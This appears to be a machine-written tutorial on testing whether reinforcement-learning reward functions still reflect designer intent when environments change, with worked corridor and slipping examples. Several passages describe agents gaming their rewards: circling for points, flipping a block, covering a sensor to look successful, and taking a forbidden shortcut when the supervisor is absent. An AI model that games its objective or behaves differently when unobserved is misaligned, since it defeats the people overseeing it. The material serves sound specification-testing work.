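# Testing whether a reward specification still captures the designer's intent when the environment changes

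## What a reward specification is and how a changed environment breaks it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting, receives a number after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring larger totals. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits the method with superhuman play at Go and poker, control of the plasma in fusion reactors, and some of today's language models' skill at mathematics and code.

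The reward function is the rule that assigns numerical rewards to an agent. A person may write it by hand, a program may estimate it from human judgements, or a second program may grade the agent's work. Its designers have particular settings in mind, and behaviour that earns a high total reward in those settings can be wrong in others. A test for this keeps the reward function fixed, changes the setting, and checks whether the behaviour that earns the most reward is still what the designers wanted.

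### Environment, policy, reward and intent

The environment is everything in the decision problem except the reward: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the starting state, and the transition probabilities (or dynamics), which give the chance of each next state from the present state and action. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The reward function gives a number to each step. The total over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, is the return, and designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number below 1:

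return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the eleventh step adds about 3.5 to the return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and several policies may tie.

For testing, a reward specification consists of the reward function, the discount factor γ and the rules that end an episode. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses M∖r for a decision problem with its reward removed, which is close to what a test varies. The paper treats γ as part of the environment, but for testing it fits better with the reward, because the designer chooses it and a different choice can change which behaviour is optimal. The same is true of the rules that end an episode.

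None of this contains the intent, which is what the designer wants done, stated without reference to the reward function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this as communication, in which a designer who cannot exactly specify their preferences over outcomes gives the agent a proxy to optimise. The agent receives information about the task only as sums of numbers. If two quite different intentions produce the same ranking of policies in the training environment, training there cannot distinguish between them.

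*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a Lego-stacking task in which the reward left out much of what the designers intended. They wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They add that a better algorithm makes the problem worse, since it can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss.

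Testing a reward requires a measurable stand-in for the designer's intent. This is the task metric, a measure of success that the training does not use as its reward. For the Lego task, it could be the share of episodes that end with red on blue. A reward is valid in an environment if its optimal policies there are also best by the task metric. Any shortfall is called regret, which Dharna and colleagues define in the usual way as optimal performance minus the agent's actual performance. In a test of the reward, "performance" has to mean the task metric, because the block-flipping agent may have had no regret when measured by its own reward.

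A reward specification is valid only relative to an environment. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward and expected that an agent seeking a high score would finish the race. Instead, the boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, circled there, caught fire repeatedly, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues doubt, though they did not test this, that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had no lagoon. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment. A much smaller example lets us check this claim by arithmetic.

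### A corridor with a pit

An agent stands in a corridor with a goal in one direction and a pit one step away in the other. Each step gives a reward of −1. Reaching the goal gives +10 and ends the episode. Entering the pit also ends the episode but adds no reward or penalty of its own. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal and stay out of the pit.

When the goal is 5 steps away, walking to it earns 10 − 5 = +5, while stepping into the pit earns −1. The optimal policy is to walk to the goal, and a designer who watches this happen has good reason to think the reward is correct. In a longer corridor, with the goal n steps away, the walk earns 10 − n and the pit still earns −1. The two are equal at 11 steps, and from 12 steps on the optimal policy is to step into the pit.

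| Steps to the goal | Return for walking to the goal, no discounting | The same with γ = 0.9 | Return for the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 | +2.5 | −1 |
| 8 | +2 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 9 | +1 | −1.8 | −1 |
| 11 | −1 | −3.4 | −1 |
| 12 | −2 | −4.0 | −1 |
| 30 | −20 | −9.1 | −1 |

Neither the reward nor the designer's wishes have changed. At 30 steps, an agent that jumps straight into the pit has zero regret under the written reward but fails completely on any sensible task metric. The discounted column shows why γ is part of the specification. With γ = 0.9, the reward already breaks at 9 steps, because discounting shrinks the distant +10 far more than the first few step costs.

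The map need not change either. Suppose the floor becomes slick, so that half of all attempted steps leave the agent where it was. Each move now takes two attempts on average, which doubles the expected step penalty. The expected return is then −2 for the pit and 10 − 2n for a goal n steps away, so without discounting the pit gives the higher return once the goal is 7 or more steps away. A designer who tested only on a dry floor with the goal 7 steps away would have seen nothing wrong.

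All this happens because the step penalty gives the agent an incentive to end the episode. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) notes the same effect in simulated balancing tasks, where an agent that collects negative rewards may do best to end the episode as early as it can. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, reduces the effect to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and stop. Stopping early lowers the total reward if every step gives a reward of +1, and raises it if every step gives −1.

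The obvious fix is to add a penalty for the pit. A penalty of 20 makes the pit worth −21 and moves the tie from 11 steps to 31, which is enough if no corridor is that long. The project notes of a driving simulation, *reward redesign*, describe the same problem with larger numbers. There the reward was never positive. With the simulator's built-in safety control on, driving well and holding down the accelerator earned about the same. With the control off, the agent lost about 0.5 per step, or about 2,500 over a full episode of 5,000 steps, but only 1 for a collision, so it learned to crash early. These are one project's working notes and not a controlled study, but the arithmetic is the same as in the corridor.

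### Three failures that look alike

We cannot tell why an agent ended up in a pit just from seeing it there. The reward may be wrong in the new environment, as in the long corridor, or it may be right but the agent has learned to pursue something else. The agent may also not know how to do the task.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows clearly that a bad reward and a bad learner can produce the same behaviour. An agent moves on a five-by-five grid with a goal worth +10 eight steps from the start, pits four steps from the start, a penalty of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.95. Jueng changed the pit reward from its usual −10 to +5 and trained the agent by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. The agent ended in a pit in all ten runs. The grid is small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly, and under the edited reward that policy still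 goes to the goal, for a return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent missed this policy because it kept falling into the nearer pit, which ended the episode, so it seldom got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng reports first misreading this case as a faulty reward. With the pit reward at +20, the agent's behaviour looked the same, but the optimal policy also went to the pit, for a return of 16.86. The optimal policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774.

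Jueng varied the reward and kept the grid fixed, but changing the grid can also make a reward invalid. If the pit stays at +5 and the goal moves from 8 steps away to 15, the value of walking to the goal drops to about 3.9, just under the pit's 4.0. The reward looked odd but was valid in the original grid, and now it is invalid. The agent's behaviour would not reveal the change, because it was already falling into pits.

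An agent can also be competent but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The training reward is correct, but the agent learns a goal that only coincided with it during training. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent learned to run to the end of a level, where a coin had always been, and ran past the coin once it was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a wrong goal with a missing skill in one environment, with a correct reward in both cases. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a guide that took a wrong order, it followed skilfully and accumulated negative reward, but it got stuck when its view was turned upside down.

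Real cases are harder to diagnose than these. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal often leads to incompetence too, which makes the two hard to separate outside the laboratory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a faulty objective and a badly generalised goal can occur together, so finding one does not rule out the other.

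A recent robot-arm experiment shows how easily a tester could blame the reward for a failure of the policy. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach a target past two pillars that its inputs did not include. One version of the reward penalised collisions and each step taken, but did not reward keeping a distance from the pillars. The arm learned to pass within 9.6 mm of them. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm without retraining the arm, the share of runs that reached the target without a collision fell below 10 percent. The old policy failed because it could not detect the change. The reward still penalises hitting a wide pillar, and an arm trained among wide pillars might well learn to go round them.

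Whether the reward is at fault depends on the designer's intent. If the intent was "reach the target without touching these pillars", the reward may be fine. If it was "keep enough clearance to cope with pillars of unknown size", which is what Hao wanted, then the reward left out something essential even at 30 mm. Adding a penalty for coming close to a pillar widened the clearance to 47.9 mm and kept the success rate above 88 percent at every radius in the test, but it made the path about 19 percent longer. Deciding between the two verdicts requires a statement of intent, preferably one that predates the results, because the success rates alone are not enough.

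A test of a reward specification has to show whether the reward itself is at fault. It is at fault if the best policy under the written reward, in the new environment, does poorly on the task metric. An agent that learned a different goal, or learned too little, is not evidence of a fault in the reward.

### Earlier work

The idea of scoring a reward function across many environments came from cognitive science. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked what rewards evolution would build into an animal. They defined the best reward function as the one whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments, with fitness measured separately from reward. In one experiment, a creature gained fitness only from being fed, but it could not eat while thirsty, and food and water were placed in randomly chosen corners of a grid. Of the 3,240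 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst, although water contributed nothing to fitness directly. A good reward function reflected the creature's need for water, which stayed constant even though the water's location varied between environments.

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compared a reward function to a program, the environment to its input and the policy to its output. They observed that a program should work on all its inputs, but reward values often need changing when the environment changes. They gave a small example in which, once the chance of slipping rises, no penalty produces the intended behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, but only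 in the environments the designer had in mind. For example, a reward written for grass and dirt is not reliable evidence of how the designer wants a robot to treat lava.

### The order of a test

Before looking at any results, the tester writes down the intent, chooses a task metric to stand for it, and lists the changes under which the reward should still work. In a small environment, the tester can calculate the return of each rival behaviour, as with the corridor, and solve for the point where their order flips. In a larger one, the tester solves the task again in each configuration (one particular setting of the things that vary, such as the length of the corridor) under the unchanged reward, and scores the resulting policies by the task metric. Comparing them with the true optimum, or with the best policy anyone can find, then separates reward faults from learning faults. When there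 are too many configurations to go through, an automated search can look for those with the highest regret. Some checks compare the reward function with the intent on recorded or invented behaviour and need no training, so the tester can run them early and often. The tester then decides whether the specification is robust enough for the environments in which it will be used and, if not, repairs it and repeats the test on configurations not used in the repair.

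## Stating the intent and the changes it should survive

To test whether a reward function captures the designer's intent, the tester needs a statement of the task that is not derived from the reward. A tester who scored agents by return would give the maximum score to the agent that steps into the pit in the 30-step corridor.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a thought experiment to separate the task from the reward. Alice decides what task she wants done, then looks for a reward that will get Bob, a learning agent who responds only to reward, to do it. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as a way of conveying the task to Bob rather than as its definition. If Alice writes down only the reward, a tester has no statement of the task to check it against.

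Alice's definition can take several forms. Some take far more work than others, and each misses certain failures.

### Success rates

The simplest way to state the intent is with a task metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use a language model to write and revise reward functions, gives the example of a robot that should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward adds up terms for reaching, lifting and holding, because agents often learn slowly when the only signal is success or failure. The metric is the share of episodes with a full two-second hold, so eight successes in ten episodes score 0.8.

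A success rate is easy to compute once a simulator can detect success, but it doesn't measure anything outside the definition of success. An arm that jerks about while it holds the cube also scores 0.8. Small choices in the definition affect the score too. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, an episode usually counts as a success if the success flag is on for at least one step, so an arm that puts an object in place and then knocks it away can pass.

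*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in tests of robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The usual check for "pick the apple" is whether the robot is holding the apple at the end. This doesn't detect whether the robot hit something on the way, or dropped the apple and picked it up again. Someone also has to write a new check for each instruction, and people phrase the same instruction in many ways.

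### A hidden performance function

A tester can replace the yes-or-no check with a full scoring rule that the agent never sees. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid environments built this way. Each has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which captures what the designers want. In most of them, reaching the goal adds 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

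When R and R* differ, Leike and colleagues call the environment a specification problem. They trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on each of these environments. In the four environments below, both algorithms earned high reward but scored poorly on the hidden function, R*.

| Environment | What the reward counts | What the hidden function counts | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
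| Box in the way | Reaching the goal quickly | The same, minus 5 if the box ends up against a wall or 10 if it ends up in a corner | To ignore whether the box could be moved back |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, minus 30 for crossing a forbidden tile while the supervisor is there | The same, with the 30 deducted whether or not the supervisor is there | To take the short cut when the supervisor was away |
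| Boat race | 3 points for each arrow tile entered clockwise | Net clockwise progress round the track | To go back and forth over one tile |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | To put a bucket over its head, so that every tomato looked watered |

When R and R* are identical, a poor score indicates a problem with the learner. In the lava world, the agent trains on a map with a bridge across a lava lake and is tested on a map where the bridge is shifted by one cell. Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the test map, and some agents ran straight into the lava. The reward still described the task correctly, so the learned policy was at fault.

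A designer who can write R* should sometimes just train on it. But a tester often has information that the training signal will lack once the agent is deployed. For example, a simulator stores which tomatoes are wet, while a real robot has only its camera. Also, once the designer trains on R*, it is no longer an independent check, so the tester needs another one.

The main drawback is that each hidden function fits one environment. Leike and colleagues say that theirs do not necessarily carry over to other instances of the same problem. For example, a penalty for boxes in corners does not help when the next room contains a vase. A single score also contains trade-offs that the designer may not have noticed. In the box environment, an agent that stands still for 100 steps scores −100, far below one that reaches the goal and leaves the box stuck in a corner. That ranking may be right for a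 box, but a designer who cared more about the obstacle than about reaching the goal would want the opposite.

### Lists and rankings of behaviour

Abel and colleagues define a task by the behaviour it allows or prefers, without using scores. They offer three definitions, each for a given environment and for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

**A set of acceptable policies** is any non-empty set of policies that Alice would accept. For example, the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid has four acceptable policies: always moving left, right, up or down. A reward expresses such a task, in the main sense of the term, if all the acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy earns strictly less.

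No reward function that depends only on the agent's position can do that for the four directions. A smaller case shows how this kind of obstacle arises. Suppose there are two states and two actions, the agent passes through both states whatever it does, and Alice wants it to use a different action in each. A policy's return is then a part from the first state plus a part from the second. Write V₁₂ for the return from using action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Then

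V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If the two acceptable policies on the left both earn the maximum reward, the two policies on the right must also earn it, and Alice did not want those.

A test only has to check that every optimal policy is acceptable, not that every acceptable policy is optimal. For example, a reward of +1 for each move to the left makes "always left" optimal, and Alice accepts that policy. So a reward can pass the test in a given environment even when no reward could express the whole task there.

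**A policy ordering** ranks policies and may leave some pairs unranked. Abel and colleagues use a textbook grid of four squares by three, with one wall, a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best policy, but it does not distinguish an agent that stays at the start forever from one that walks into the fire. An ordering can rank staying at the start above walking into the fire. This is useful in testing because trained agents are seldom optimal, and the designer will want to know whether the reward also ranks near-optimal policies sensibly.

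**A trajectory ordering** ranks particular runs by what happened in them. Formally, it is a partial ordering of sequences of N state–action pairs that begin at the starting state. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty. A tester can apply such an ordering to recorded runs without knowing the policy behind them. But the ordering is based on outcomes and leaves out risk, since a reckless driver who gets home safely produces the same kind of record as a careful one.

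These definitions are precise, but writing them out takes a lot of work. The small grid has nine squares where the agent must choose among four moves, which makes 4⁹, or 262,144, deterministic policies. That is too many to rank by hand, so in practice Alice needs a rule that generates the ranking. Her list also stops working when the map changes, because a policy for the old map doesn't specify a move in a new room. She could write a new list for each map, but there may be no single reward that fits all of them, a result the next section returns to.

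### Formulas over labels

One way to get a statement that survives a change of map is to leave the map out of it. The designer chooses a few labels, such as "goal" and "collision", and writes a formula about when they should occur. In linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, "reach the goal at some point and never collide" is

◇ goal ∧ □ ¬collision

where ◇ means "at some point", □ means "always", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

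Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call this kind of objective environment-generic. A separate labelling function connects it to each environment by assigning labels to states and actions. In their example, a small grid has squares (1,0) and (2,0) labelled "fire" and (3,0) labelled "goal". The objective is a reward machine, which is a reward function with a small memory of past events. It gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches a square labelled "goal" and not "fire". On a larger grid, the designer can keep the same machine and only has to relabel the squares.

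However, the relabelling can go wrong. If the new grid has a flooded square and the labelling function only detects fire, an agent that drives through the water still satisfies the formula. The tester has to recheck the labels in every new environment, particularly when it contains a kind of object the old one lacked.

A tester has to add a deadline to a requirement that the agent reach the goal "at some point", because no finite run can prove that the agent would never have reached it. Signal temporal logic, a related language, has time limits built in.

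People find these formulas hard to read, too. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people to judge formulas in signal temporal logic that constrained a team's movements in a game of capture the flag. For each formula, participants said whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45 percent of the time on average. The first answer was correct for half of the formulas, so someone who always chose it would have scored about 50 percent.

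Participants were usually right about valid formulas, but when a formula allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, and nearly as confident as when they were right. A designer who writes the intent as a formula could therefore miss that it permits failure. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference, though people who knew formal methods did somewhat better. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, began from a similar worry that even trained people misread it. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

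An easy precaution is to write out a few runs the designer would accept and a few they would reject, then check that the formula sorts them correctly. The rejected runs matter more, given where Siu's participants went wrong.

### Human ratings and a faulty yardstick

The designer can also skip the formal statement and have people watch the agent. People notice things that nobody thought to write down, but they are slow and expensive, and they can only judge what they can see.

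*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD and compares methods that have a language model write a reward, train an agent on it, and revise the reward based on the result. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents. They rated every clip for completion (whether the agent did the task) and most of them for naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected).

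The worst case was HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. The reference there was the benchmark's own reward function, which combines posture, forward speed and low effort. The methods under test never saw its code. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75 percent of this reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The raters gave the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings on HumanoidBench, so it does not show that high scorers moved more strangely than low scorers. Odd movement is also a failure only if the designer cares about how the robot moves. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand provide better evidence. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the learned policies. Rocking in place is not walking on any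 reading of the task, so the reference reward was wrong here, and a tester who trusted it would have passed rewards that should have failed.

The match between ratings and scores varied widely across sets of tasks. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the two measures put the clips in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Set of tasks | Correlation between human completion ratings and benchmark score |
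|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robot carer) | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 |

A low correlation does not show which measure is wrong. People judged more accurately than the benchmark on HumanoidBench, but probably less accurately on Assistax. There they rated completion higher than the benchmark did, because from the camera's distance they often could not tell whether the tool was touching the patient. Force is just as hard to see. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on its reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

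These numbers are rough because there were only two raters, both study authors. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. On the clips both rated, their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 and their naturalness ratings at only 0.54. The HumanoidBench figure is based on two tasks and has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.47.

Replacing the human raters with a model saves money, but the model can be less accurate on high-scoring policies. The study also had Claude Opus 5 rate clips for completion. On poor policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings were, but on high-scoring policies they differed from the score by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. A tester who wants to distinguish a good reward from a very good one would be relying on the model where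 it is least accurate.

It therefore makes sense to use two measures that miss different errors, such as a force sensor and a human viewer's judgment, and to look closely at the runs where they disagree. It also helps to script a few obviously bad policies, as BIRD did, and check whether the measure rejects them.

### Rules for how behaviour should change

Sometimes nobody can write a complete standard for judging behavior. The designer of a robot may not know the best path through a cluttered room, but still know that moving a lamp in the far corner should not change that path. Software testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. It specifies how a change in the input should affect the output, without specifying what either output should be.

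*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) explains the idea with factorials. If a program gives r for n!, it should give r × (n + 1) for (n + 1)!. A tester can check this without knowing the value of either factorial. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing trained policies, state the general form. For a program P and any two inputs x and y,

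r_in(x, y) ⟹ r_out(P(x), P(y))

In words, if the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. For example, x and y could be the same spaceship landing under normal and doubled gravity, and the rule would be that the agent uses more thrust under doubled gravity.

Gross and colleagues tried one such rule on Cart Pole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The rule was that an agent that succeeds from some starting position should also succeed when the pole starts closer to vertical, since that is easier. They found more than 100 cases in which the trained policy succeeded from the harder start but failed from the easier one.

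For robots that follow instructions, Valle and colleagues sort the rules into two families. In one, the robot's path should stay the same:

- the instruction says "grab" instead of "pick";
- someone adds an object far from the target;
- the light gets a little brighter or dimmer.

In the other, the path should change:

- the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple";
- someone moves the target.

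Real robots never repeat a path exactly, so "the same" means that the distance between the two paths stays below a threshold δ. For a moved target, the rule has a lower limit and an upper one. If the target moves by Δp, the distance d between the old path and the new one should satisfy

α‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β‖Δp‖

A robot below the lower limit has hardly reacted to the move, and one above the upper limit has overreacted. The tester has to choose δ, α and β, which affect how many failures are counted.

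In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) use rules about how long a task should take. A household agent should not finish sooner because it had to take a detour, replace one of its actions with an irrelevant one, or meet a stricter success condition, or because the furniture changed material. One agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when the researchers added an intermediate stop. Across four navigation models, the tests found violations in 31.9 percent of cases on average.

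These rules need care, because a plausible rule can be false. A detour can never shorten the best route for an agent that knows the map, but these agents were searching unfamiliar homes, where a detour can happen to lead past the target. The 367-step route was longer than necessary in hindsight, but that doesn't show that the agent decided badly. In another of Wu and colleagues' cases, dimmer light cut the route to a bed from 149 steps to 44, apparently because the bed stood out better against the background. They had correctly classed lighting as irrelevant to the task, but it affected what the agent could see.

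All these tools test trained policies. To test a reward instead, let P(x) be the optimal policy under the written reward in environment x. If this policy violates a correct rule, that counts against the reward. In the corridor, a suitable rule is that a longer corridor should not change which way the agent goes. The optimal policy walks to the goal in a 10-step corridor but into the pit in a 12-step one, so the reward breaks the rule, which the tester can establish without a task metric.

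If the tester uses a trained policy in place of the optimal one, the same kind of violation may not be evidence about the reward. *The Robot Is Not Its Description* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which researchers trained three policies to control many different robot bodies, with a description of the body as part of each policy's input. They then rewrote the descriptions without changing the robots or the task. The average return over 80 robots fell from about 4,030 to 1.44 percent of that, and on some robots the policies did worse than applying no force at all. Since only the descriptions had changed, the fault lay in how the policies used them.

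Passing a metamorphic test is weaker evidence than failing one. Gross and colleagues point out that a program can satisfy the metamorphic relations that a correct program must satisfy and still be incorrect. For example, a reward that sends the agent into the pit in every corridor, long or short, obeys the rule about length. The tester therefore needs at least one environment where someone has checked the behaviour directly.

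### A table of changes

The same reasoning helps to decide which changes to test. For each change, the tester asks whether the stated intent implies the same behaviour as before, implies different behaviour that the tester can describe in advance, or does not cover the change because the designer never considered it.

A household delivery robot might have this statement of intent: *Within ten minutes, the robot puts the parcel from the hall on the kitchen table, undamaged, and touches no people, pets or furniture on the way.* The tester can fill in the table without looking at the reward, and probably should, because knowing the reward makes it tempting to excuse whatever behavior it encourages.

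| What changes | Example | The intent implies | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot starts in the bedroom instead of at its charger | Same behaviour | Fetch the parcel and put it on the table |
| Layout | The table is now by the window | Different behaviour | Put the parcel on the table in its new place |
| Layout | The kitchen door is shut | Silent | Wait, call someone or leave the parcel outside? |
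| Transition probabilities | A wet floor doubles the stopping distance | Different behaviour | Brake earlier and leave more room |
| Episode length | Training episodes end after eight minutes instead of ten | Same behaviour | Deliver the parcel |
| Discount factor | γ drops from 0.99 to 0.95 | Same behaviour | Deliver the parcel |
| New kind of object | A half-finished jigsaw lies on the hall floor | Silent | Drive over it, go round it or turn back? |
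| New action | A new arm can throw the parcel on to the table | Silent | Is throwing all right if the parcel survives? |
| Greater skill | The robot learns to push chairs aside | Same behaviour | Go round the chairs |
| Sensors | The bumper stops registering light contact | Same behaviour | Avoid light contact anyway |
| Scoring | The camera accepts any brown box as the parcel | Same behaviour | Bring the real parcel |

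"Same behaviour" means the same in the respects the statement mentions. A robot that starts in the bedroom takes a different route, but it still gets the parcel to the table and leaves the furniture untouched. If the tester compared paths, as Valle and colleagues do, this row would look like a failure.

The table includes episode length and the discount factor, although they belong to the reward specification, because engineers often adjust them when they move an agent to a new setting. Within limits, these adjustments do not change what the designer wants. But if the trip takes nine minutes, an eight-minute episode makes delivery impossible, and the statement includes no instruction for a parcel the robot cannot deliver in time.

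In the last three rows, the reward can stop matching the intent even though the house itself doesn't change. The absent-supervisor and tomato gridworlds are examples of this kind of failure, as is the flipped Lego block.

When the stated intent doesn't cover a change, the tester should ask the designer. Failing the reward instead would replace the designer's intent with the tester's own preference. One household might want the robot to treat the jigsaw like furniture, and another might not mind a few scattered pieces. The lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example is the same kind of case. The tester adds the designer's answer to the statement and updates the entry before running the test. If the designer doesn't mind what the robot does, any behaviour passes. If nobody can reach the designer, the tester should record that row as "not tested".

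Each entry also needs a range. If the table moves to the window, the robot should deliver there, but if it moves upstairs, a robot on wheels may be unable to reach it, and the intent again doesn't specify what the robot should do. "Different behaviour" is also too vague to test until the tester says how different. For the wet floor, "leave more room" could become "keep at least twice the usual distance from people", in proportion to the longer stopping distance. A robot that slows down so much that it takes an hour would keep that distance but miss the ten-minute limit, so the tester has to check both.

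## Calculating where a reward breaks: a worked example

The slipping example from Littman and colleagues is small enough that a tester can calculate by hand how far the transition probabilities can shift before the reward stops capturing the designer's intent. Trying to repair the reward shows that some faults can't be fixed by choosing a better number.

The agent first chooses between two actions. Action a1 takes it through a bad state, such as a bump against a table, and then to the goal. Action a2 has probability 1 − p of taking it through a clean state to the goal, and probability p of taking it to another bad state, where it stays forever. The designer wants to maximize the chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That chance is 0 for a1 and 1 − p for a2, so a2 is the right choice for every p below 1.

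### Solving for the breaking point

Suppose the reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Action a1 incurs the penalty once and reaches the goal one step later:

return for a1 = −r + γ

Action a2 reaches the goal at the same time with probability 1 − p, and otherwise incurs the penalty on every step from then on:

return for a2 = (1 − p)γ − p(r + γr + γ²r + …) = (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ)

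So a2 has the higher return when

r(1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ

| Slip probability p | Penalties r that make a2 optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.053 |
| 0.10 | above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | no positive penalty |

With γ = 0.8, an endless stay in a bad state counts as 1/(1 − γ) = 5 visits. Action a2 therefore leads to 5p bad visits on average, and a1 to exactly one. The two are equal at p = 0.2, and above that, a larger penalty lowers the return of a2 more than that of a1. The designer cares about the chance of having no bad visits, but the return depends on their average number.

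A tester usually has a fixed penalty and wants to know which slip probabilities it works for. Solving the same inequality for p gives p < r/(5r + 0.8). A penalty of 1 works up to p = 0.172, a penalty of 10 up to 0.197, and a penalty of 100 up to 0.1997. No penalty works at or above p = 0.2. In general this ceiling is 1 − γ, so raising γ to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead lowers the ceiling from 0.2 to 0.01.

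Littman and colleagues mention in a footnote that a negative penalty, which is a bonus, works at p = 0.3 if it is larger than 0.48. With a bonus of 0.5 per bad step, a2 returns 1.31 and a1 returns 1.30. But a2 has the higher return only because the agent might get stuck where it can collect the bonus forever. At p = 0.1 the same bonus makes a1 optimal. So a reward can be valid in one environment by accident, and a tester who checked only p = 0.3 would wrongly accept it.

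### Repairs with memory

An obvious repair is to penalise only the first bad state, which takes one bit of memory. Getting stuck now costs r once, and a2 is optimal when

r > pγ/(1 − p)

This removes the ceiling at 0.2, but the penalty needed still depends on p. It has to exceed 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.34 at p = 0.3, 7.2 at p = 0.9 and 79.2 at p = 0.99. A penalty of 8 is enough if the designer knows that p will never exceed 0.9, but no single penalty works for every p below 1.

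It works better to use the memory to withhold the goal reward once the agent has entered a bad state. Then a1 returns 0 even without a penalty, a2 returns 0.8(1 − p), and a2 is optimal for every p below 1.

Littman and colleagues describe their repair in words as a penalty for the first bad state and none for later ones, but the best action would then still depend on p. Their formal construction is stronger. They express the task as a formula, "no bad state until the goal". A single bad state makes the formula fail permanently, so the agent can no longer earn the reward for satisfying it. They also write that maximising the chance of satisfying the formula leads to a1 for every p. By their argument it should lead to a2, since a1 always fails the formula, so this looks like a misprint.

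Ending the episode at the first bad state has the same effect as withholding the goal reward, and it needs no memory. But if the reward also includes a penalty per step, the agent can score higher by ending the episode early, as it did in the corridor with the pit. A real robot also keeps operating after a bump, and the designer probably cares what it does next.

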